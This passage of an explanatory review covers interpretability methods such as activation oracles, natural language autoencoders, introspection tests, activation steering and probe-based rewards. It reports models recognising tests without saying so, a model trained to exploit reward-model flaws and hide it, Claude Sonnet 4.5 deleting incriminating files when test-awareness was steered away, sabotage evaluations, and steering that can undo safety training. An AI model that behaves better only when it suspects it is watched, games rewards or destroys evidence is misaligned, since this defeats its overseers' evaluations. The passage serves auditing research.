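| Confidence: number the oracle writes | 52% | 40% | 50% | 53% |
| Confidence: agreement among 20 answers | 83% | 85% | 72% | 89% |
| Confidence: scores of the candidate words | 94% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

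The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as 100 almost every time. The oracles' wrong free-text answers were mostly words like "secret" and "password". In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still scored highest in a list of candidates, so the oracles had extracted more information than their answers showed. But an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such list. The best option is then to ask the same question twenty times and count how often the same answer comes back, though this takes twenty times as much compute.

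An oracle can also inherit the problem it is meant to find, since it starts as a copy of a model. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles trained from a model with an odd behaviour rarely identified that behaviour. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, oracles trained on the activations of secret-keeping models could work out the secret word and still not reveal it.

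### Translating activations into text and back

Probes and oracles answer questions that someone has thought to ask. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes an activation without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation:

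$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})}\big[\,\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\big],$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the smaller the reconstruction error.

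The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the descriptions brought it down to 0.15, the score would be 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

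This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would attend to at the end of a passage. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty also helped keep the descriptions readable.

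The two models might still have developed a private code within normal-looking English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early training versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned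 the language of the reply long before the switch and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

The model seemed fixated on working out the user's "real" native language from faint cues. This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and the researchers searched for such examples and found them. A developer can fix this kind of fault by correcting or removing the examples, without using any internal reading as a training signal. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, because the researchers could check the training data directly.

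In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before the tool returned its result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how much each feature contributes to an output, gave further evidence that the model had worked out the answer early.

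The descriptions also suggested that the model often recognised tests without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, but declined. Its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but one description read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to being tested. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

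Nobody can observe directly whether the model "believed" it was in a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. The measured rate rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. These results support using the measure to compare one test with another, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is not calibrated, so a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model suspected a test 20 per cent of the time. On the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested, because the measure sampled only 50 tokens of a long answer.

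The researchers also ran a test with a known answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents were asked to find the root cause of its odd behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they had features for individual quirks but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

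The autoencoder in this test started as a copy of the altered model. This apparently did not prevent its descriptions from revealing the secret, although a similar starting point had made activation oracles less effective. The choice of layer mattered more. When an autoencoder was trained at a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned individual quirks but not the reward model.

### Changing a planned rhyme

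The descriptions show what can be decoded from an activation. To find out whether the model uses it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions and turned them back into activations. They asked Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a direction $\Delta$, which they added to the model's activation at the line break:

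$$\mathbf{h} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Still, changing the described plan changed the line the model then wrote, which is evidence that the model was using something close to that plan.

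A second experiment avoids the objection that the edit merely made the word "mouse" more likely. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. The model then gave odd numbers far more often than before, and more often than after a random change to the activation. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

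### Invented details

The descriptions often include things that are not in the text. The descriptions for the rhyme quoted an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. A description for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of its claims about details.

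Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for recurring themes and check anything important by another method. This is sensible, but the evidence that recurring claims are more reliable comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care most about claims about what a model was planning or suspecting, which can't be checked this way.

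A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, the autoencoder explained 68 per cent of the variance, but only 0.7 per cent of its claims were accurate. An autoencoder that started from normal descriptions explained 70 per cent of the variance, but only 7.6 per cent of its claims were accurate, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning.

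One likely explanation is that the false descriptions still quoted the passage's last word correctly, and what a description says about the last word matters most for reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to use. Training did remove material that carried no information. When the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, it disappeared within 100 training steps.

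Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and the experiment used relatively little data. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder was far more accurate, although its reconstruction score was only 0.61. This comparison shows that the score is a poor guide to how far to trust the descriptions.

Compute also limits the method. It takes about 500 tokens of text to describe one activation, so the researchers consider it infeasible to run on every token during reinforcement learning. A linear probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per number in the activation. An auditor could therefore use descriptions of a few suspicious passages to form a hypothesis, then build a probe to search millions of tokens for the same concept.

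### Asking the model about itself

When asked about its internal states, a model can give a convincing answer that has no connection to its activations, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about thoughts and feelings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by planting a known state in the model and checking whether the model reported it.

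Lindsey got a direction for "bread" by recording a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. He counted a response as a success only if the model named the concept correctly and said that it detected a thought before it mentioned the word. This order ensured that the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own writing.

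At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The injected state was clearly affecting its words, although the model did not report it. Even in successful trials, the model often described how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details.

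Researchers can also make a model's self-report false. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, the model later called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept "bread" into the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. This second report depended on the model's internal state, but it was false because the model had never chosen the word.

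Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could succeed in Lindsey's main test by responding to anything unusual, because every trial with an injection had something unusual in it. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models still failed to tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey had used, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection.

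Studies of the mechanisms behind the reports suggest something more complex than a habit of saying yes, though they don't settle this objection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma3-27B to two groups of features. One group responds to injections in many different directions and suppresses the other, which otherwise produces the default answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of later layers. Because the first group responds to so many kinds of injection, the model could still be detecting only that something is unusual.

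The same study shows how strongly training affects what a model reports. Gemma lacked the ability before it was trained as an assistant, and in another model whose training stages were public, the ability first appeared with preference training. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Many of its earlier denials therefore came from trained reluctance. A developer who relied on self-reports could get very different results from two versions of a model with similar internal states.

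Later tests have found other ways that models' reports of their internal states can fail. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process both images and text often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state associated with pain. The state changed the models' behaviour, a probe could decode it where the answer was forming, and the researchers could train a model to name it without error. Without that training, however, models reported pain more often than in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

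A model's denial is weak evidence that a state is absent. A report that the state is present is worth following up, but researchers still have to check it with a probe, or by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. These checks matter most for a model that might have reason to mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer their autoencoder to asking the model a follow-up question, partly because asking relies on the model to answer honestly.

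## How well does editing internal states change behaviour, compared with simply asking?

Editing a model's activations can improve its behaviour, as well as test whether it uses a concept. But instead of steering the nap assistant towards doubt, a developer could write "say when you are unsure" in the prompt, which takes a minute. Steering is worth the trouble only if it works better than asking, or works where asking fails.

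### From contrasting prompts to an edit

The most common way to steer a model has four steps.

1. An engineer writes two sets of contrasting prompts. One set asks for the behaviour ("Answer as a cautious scholar would") and the other asks for its opposite ("Answer with complete confidence").
2. The model processes both sets, and the software records its activations at one layer.
3. The difference between the two sets' average activations gives the direction

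$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{cautious}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{confident}}.$$

4. When a user asks a question, the software adds a multiple of this direction at the same layer, usually at every token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda \mathbf{v}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit, and a negative value steers away from the behaviour. To see why the strength matters, suppose an activation has only two numbers. The cautious prompts average (2, 2) and the confident ones (1, 0), so the difference is $\mathbf{v} = (1, 2)$. The nap assistant is about to write its second reference, and its activation is (1, −1). The assistant scores each continuation by multiplying these two numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. The weights are (2, −1) for the invented author's name, (1, 0) for "I am not sure of a second source", and (−6, 4) for a "perhaps" that makes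 no sense at this point. The scores are 3, 1 and −10, and each continuation's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Edited activation | Invented name | "I am not sure…" | Stray "perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 (too weak) | (2, 1) | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 (useful) | (5, 7) | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| 14 (excessive) | (15, 27) | 0% | 5% | 95% |

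Each unit of strength adds one point to the score of the useful sentence and two points to that of the stray word, so the stray word eventually scores higher despite starting much lower. Because the software edits every token, the word after "perhaps" may well be "perhaps" again. In real models, a strong edit also produces activations far outside the range that the later layers were trained on.

Engineers choose the layer and the steering strength by trying several combinations, scoring the answers for both the target behaviour and general quality, and keeping the best one. The studies below mostly edit a layer in the middle or second half of the model. The strengths they report are not comparable, because the same strength produces a larger edit with a long vector than with a short one.

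### Steering a trait

Turner and colleagues introduced this kind of addition in 2023. A year later, Rimsky and colleagues developed it into contrastive activation addition (CAA), which became a standard baseline. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes CAA as using pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question. One prompt ends with the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with an answer that doesn't, and the software records the activations at the answer. Because the question is the same, its subject matter largely cancels out in the subtraction.

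In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. They found these directions by applying the same subtraction to whole answers. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made one for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B.

1. They described altruism in a sentence, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas.
2. They collected answers to each dilemma under five prompts that asked for altruism and five that asked for the opposite.
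3. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. They kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other one less.
4. They averaged Qwen's activations over all the tokens of each answer, then averaged the differences between the paired answers. They used the result for layer 20 of the model's 28.

At run time, an engineer can measure the trait by checking how far an activation lies along the vector, or change the trait by steering with it. Sun and Zhang tested steering in economic games. In one, the model received 100 dollars and decided how much to give to another player. It gave 15 dollars on average without steering and up to 55 at a strength of 3. Steering away from altruism had little effect down to a strength of −2, and below that the model became more generous, so selfishness may not be simply the reverse of the altruism direction. At strengths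 beyond 3 in either direction, the model gave reasons that didn't match its choice and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

Steering changed the model's writing more reliably than its actions. In a game about compensating a player it had harmed, raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the model's altruism rating but increased the payment by only half. When the model had to decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had betrayed it, a forgiveness vector made its answers sound more forgiving but lowered the amount it sent. The model explained that small sums were a careful way to rebuild trust. A judge that rates only the tone of such answers would overestimate the effect of steering, and most comparisons of steering with prompting rely on judges that rate text.

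### Steering against prompting

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared editing internal states with prompting on 50 behaviours, using Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 200 examples and added it to the model's internal state at layer 15. They also prompted the same model with a description of the person it should be. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

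| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For style, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has, but can't supply the knowledge needed to impersonate someone. This makes sense, because a single direction can make an answer more sociable but is unlikely to hold the facts of Marie Curie's life. However, in a separate test of different steering strengths, the stock characters reached higher peak scores than the personality traits, and the paper doesn't explain why.

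Steering did slightly better than prompting on traits, but its answers were much less relevant and coherent. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. These averages may include strengths that no engineer would choose in practice. Still, relevance and coherence fell steadily as the strength rose, while the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Bas and Novak also found no way to predict from a vector how well it would work, as the distance between the contrasting examples had almost no correlation with its success. In a test with the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering.

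Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, included fine-tuning in the comparison and combined the behaviour and its costs in one score. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma-2 models bring each one into answers to ordinary requests. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the request ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

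$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. The table shows the average scores, with all steering at layer 20.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.73 | 1.08 |
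| Fine-tuning all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.71 | not tested |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ReFT-r1, steering with a direction trained on example answers | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Steering with a difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Steering with a linear probe's weights | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Prompting worked better than editing internal states on both models, and by a much wider margin on the larger one, which follows instructions better. The difference-of-means method did better at an earlier layer of the smaller model, but its score there, 0.30, was still far below prompting's.

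The last row is surprising because linear probes were among the best methods in AxBench for detecting concepts. The invented-citation probe from the previous section suggests one reason why a direction that is useful for detecting a concept can work badly for editing. Its weights were (−2, 2), and the −2 only cancelled an unrelated influence on both numbers. Steering with those weights would lower the first number, although it had nothing to do with whether a citation was invented. Steering with the difference of means, (0, 2), would change only the second number.

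Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because their features were poorly named. They renamed the features by matching them to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. When they tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, steering Gemma-2-9B scored close to what LoRA had scored in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and it also did better on these concepts than on AxBench's, which were harder. Keeping only the best matches makes the result less useful to a developer, who needs to steer a particular concept whether or not it has a good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research.

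### Making the edit from a sentence

With the methods so far, someone has to find or build a new direction for every concept. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a second network to produce the direction from a written request, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". This network starts as a copy of the model it steers, with some of the later layers removed. It processes the request $s$ and also receives the steered model's activations on the user's question $x$. Its output is a vector $\Delta(s, x)$, which the software adds to the steered model's activations at layer 20. Training minimises

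$$-\log \pi\big(y \mid x;\; \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \Delta(s, x)\big),$$

where $y$ is an example answer that fulfils the request. Only the second network's weights change.

After training on about 16,000 requests, HyperSteer matched prompting on those requests, with AxBench scores of 0.74 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.09 on the larger. On new requests it scored 0.61 and 0.93, below prompting's 0.76 and 1.09 but above ReFT-r1, which trains a separate direction for each concept. A version that produced the vector without access to the user's question scored only 0.37 and 0.63 on new requests, so the best edit for a concept seems to depend heavily on the question.

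LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, much as activation oracles do. To control the other model, a user writes a question and the desired answer, such as "Is the assistant sure of its source?" and "No". The software works backwards through the question-answering model to find a change to the other model that would make this answer more likely. Changing a natural language autoencoder's description also turns words into an edit, as in the experiment that replaced a planned rabbit with a mouse.

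All three methods combine the two routes, because a person writes a request in ordinary language and the software then changes the model's internal states. But the person could put the same request in the prompt, and HyperSteer did worse than prompting on new requests.

### What else the edit changes

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the AxBench comparison with 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They also measured many more side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematical ability, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. The table gives some of their results for Gemma-2-2B, as changes from the unmodified model's scores on AxBench's three 0-to-2 scales. The most effective steering method, A-PSR, learns directions at every layer and varies the steering strength from token to token.

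| | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, so the original ranking no longer holds for the best new methods. But Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects and found that, on both Gemma models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more harm. The average gives all eleven equal weight, and a developer who cared mostly about the concept might still prefer A-PSR. Both models are small and date from 2024, although in AxBench prompting gained the most from moving to a larger model.

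Some side effects are helpful. Yang and colleagues found that some weak edits slightly improved scores unrelated to the concept. Reversing the direction of the edit removed the improvement or turned it into a decline, which suggests that the improvement came from links between concepts rather than from just any small disturbance.

The same strength can also be right for one prompt and wrong for another. In the numerical example, a strength of 4 gave the assistant an 88 per cent chance of admitting its doubt. If its activation had started at (1, −5), perhaps because the invented author seemed a better fit for that question, the same edit would have left an 88 per cent chance of the invented name. Vogels and colleagues therefore choose the strength separately for each activation:

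$$\lambda(\mathbf{h}) = \max\{\lambda : d(\mathbf{h} + \lambda\mathbf{v}) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the activations of prompts that show the behaviour, and the limit $\varepsilon$ is large enough to include 95 per cent of them. This makes the edit as strong as it can be without leaving the usual range. On Gemma-2-2B, the adaptive version raised an average steering score over seven tests from 0.43 with CAA to 0.70. Both methods did poorly on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, where CAA scored 0.02 and the adaptive version scored 0.17.

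A change of language has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues built their edits from English examples and tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept usually appeared in the answers about as strongly as before, but the answers were less relevant to the request. HyperSteer's loss of relevance on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.34 to 0.72, while prompting's rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

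Steering can also bring out a trait that nobody targeted. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character explained science in the style of a rubber duck and also discouraged people from having friends. After training alone, the model rarely or never showed either behaviour. When the researchers steered it towards the rubber-duck style, it also discouraged friendships, in up to 70 per cent of answers at the most effective settings. The same steering did not have this effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

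The two directions might have overlapped, so Hahm and colleagues removed the friendship direction from the rubber-duck vector. The steered model still discouraged friendships in up to 60 per cent of answers. When they instead asked the model to explain science like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45 per cent of answers. The steering figures are the highest from many combinations of layer and strength, while the prompting figure is an average over three prompts, so we can't tell from them which method is riskier.

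### When an edit can do what a request cannot

An engineer can adjust the strength of an edit continuously, as with the dollar amounts in Sun and Zhang's game. A prompt can ask for "slightly more" generosity, but it has no built-in scale. Sun and colleagues also point out that a model can forget its instructions or users can talk it out of them, whereas the software applies an edit at every token. This advantage is plausible for HyperSteer, but their experiments don't test it.

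Editing internal states can also produce behaviour that the model would resist if asked. Bas and Novak used steering to raise their hallucination score more than 60 points above the score from prompting. They warn that anyone with access to a model's activations could use steering to undo its safety training.

Testers can use the same property for a better purpose. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that, before release, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it did so. This left open whether it would behave as well if it did not suspect a test. Writing "this is not a test" in the prompt could not settle the question, because the model might treat that sentence as part of the test.

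Anthropic's researchers therefore chose 14 directions that might represent such suspicions and subtracted them from the model's activations. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content that had become more active during training. Each of the other four was the difference in activations between two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They applied the edits at every token and chose the strengths by trial and error, aiming for the largest effect that didn't make the answers incoherent. They excluded garbled answers from the results.

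| Test | Mentioned a test, without edit | Misaligned actions, without edit | Misaligned actions, with edits | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

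On the 100 invented scenarios, subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. In one scenario, the model had a chance before a compliance check to delete files that incriminated it. It normally refused, but it deleted them when the researchers subtracted one of the testing directions. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had influenced the refusal. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features of the same size, which reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not just the result of disturbing the model.

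Anthropic also ran 50 longer simulated interactions. Several of the edits increased concerning behaviour, mostly by making Claude Sonnet 4.5 go along with harmful instructions rather than pursue goals of its own. No edit made it behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. An earlier training version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the edits and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model's suspicion that it was being tested explained some of its good behaviour but not all of it.

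Two alternative explanations remain. A direction might combine suspicion of tests with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it weakens both, though the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad conduct. The edit might also have impaired the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without the written deliberation that usually accompanies such actions. A low rate of misbehaviour after an edit also does not prove that the model would behave well with real users, because nobody can confirm that the edit removed all of its suspicion.

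Nanda argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the experiment shows how useful simple methods can be, since the difference between a single pair of prompts was enough to change the model's behaviour. The problem it addressed remains. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal states largely distinguished tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

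## Can a reading of internal states serve as a reward in training?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes, and some scores take a lot of work to produce. To find out whether the nap assistant's second source exists, someone has to search for it, and a training run may need millions of such checks. A probe can reduce this work. A person or a strong model checks a limited number of outputs, a probe learns to predict the verdicts from the model's activations, and the probe then scores everything the model writes during training. A judge trained on expert comments also saves effort, but it works from text. Both the probe's score and the judge's score are only proxy rewards.

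### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used this method to train Gemma 3 12B, Google's open-weight model, to invent fewer facts. Their procedure uses four probes.

1. The first probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim, such as a date, a name or a citation.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next step.
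3. In a separate prompt, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. The third probe scores corrections and the fourth scores retractions. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring continuations more likely.

In one test answer, the model cited a nonexistent 2018 article on wearable electronics. It added that it was "not familiar with that specific paper" and that the reader should check the citation.

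To produce labels for training the probes, Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly five million claims from them and checked each by web search. About 65 per cent were supported, 23 per cent were not, and the rest were unclear. Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded some 660,000 of the resulting corrections and retractions. Only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew the right thing. On new examples, the second probe ranked a false claim above a true one 94 per cent of the time, and the equivalent figure for each of the other three was 88 per cent. All four probes combine activations from many tokens, which makes them more elaborate than a linear probe.

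Retracting is easier than correcting, so a model rewarded equally for both might retract everything. Prasad and colleagues therefore set the rewards at

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65 \times \mathrm{clip}(p - \lambda),$$

where $p$ is the probe's estimate that the continuation succeeds, and "clip" keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. The number $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises while retractions make up more than 40 per cent of the total. If $p$ is 0.9, a correction earns 0.9 and a retraction earns 0.585, or 0.455 once $\lambda$ has reached 0.2. A continuation that merely keeps the claim earns nothing. The original Gemma also checks that the text is readable and specific, because the probes were not trained to notice that.

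During training, the software runs the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model, and the probes, which are also frozen, read the copy's activations. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations, although it might still find wording that fools the probes. Prasad and colleagues found that the model learned to make better corrections instead, but they say that longer training could change this.

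Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost an estimated $3,818. Using Gemini for the same 9.8 million gradings would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about ninety times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per search, grading the 660,000 corrections and retractions would add about $23,000 and reduce the saving on a single run to about thirteenfold, though later runs could reuse the probes.

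### What the 58 per cent consists of

The study's main result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions, measured with the probes still running while the trained model answers. Whenever the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible responses, and the software inserts one of the highest-scoring into the answer before the model continues.

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
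|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes, responses inserted | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, responses recorded but not inserted | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, responses inserted | 57% |
| The same, choosing among 32 responses | 58% |

Without the probes, the trained model would show only the first row's improvement, from about 17.5 false claims per answer to 15.8. Of the remaining 48 points, 35 come from the effect of inserted responses on later text, where the model builds less on its earlier errors and may become more careful in general. The other 13 come from the corrections and retractions themselves.

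Training also helped with the part that needs the probes. With a single attempt and nothing inserted, the trained model corrected or retracted 52 per cent of the false claims that the probes caught, compared with 17 per cent for the original model. The reader still sees the false claim, followed by the correction, but the claim counts as removed in the calculation.

The probes missed 44 per cent of the false claims in the trained model's answers and wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model kept between 29 and 44 per cent of these true claims, but the trained model almost never did, probably because training had not rewarded it for keeping a claim. The 58 per cent figure takes these new errors into account. In about 3 per cent of answers, a mistaken response disrupted what followed. In one, the model was discussing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real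 court case, when it said it knew of no such case. It then kept retracting what it wrote about the case.

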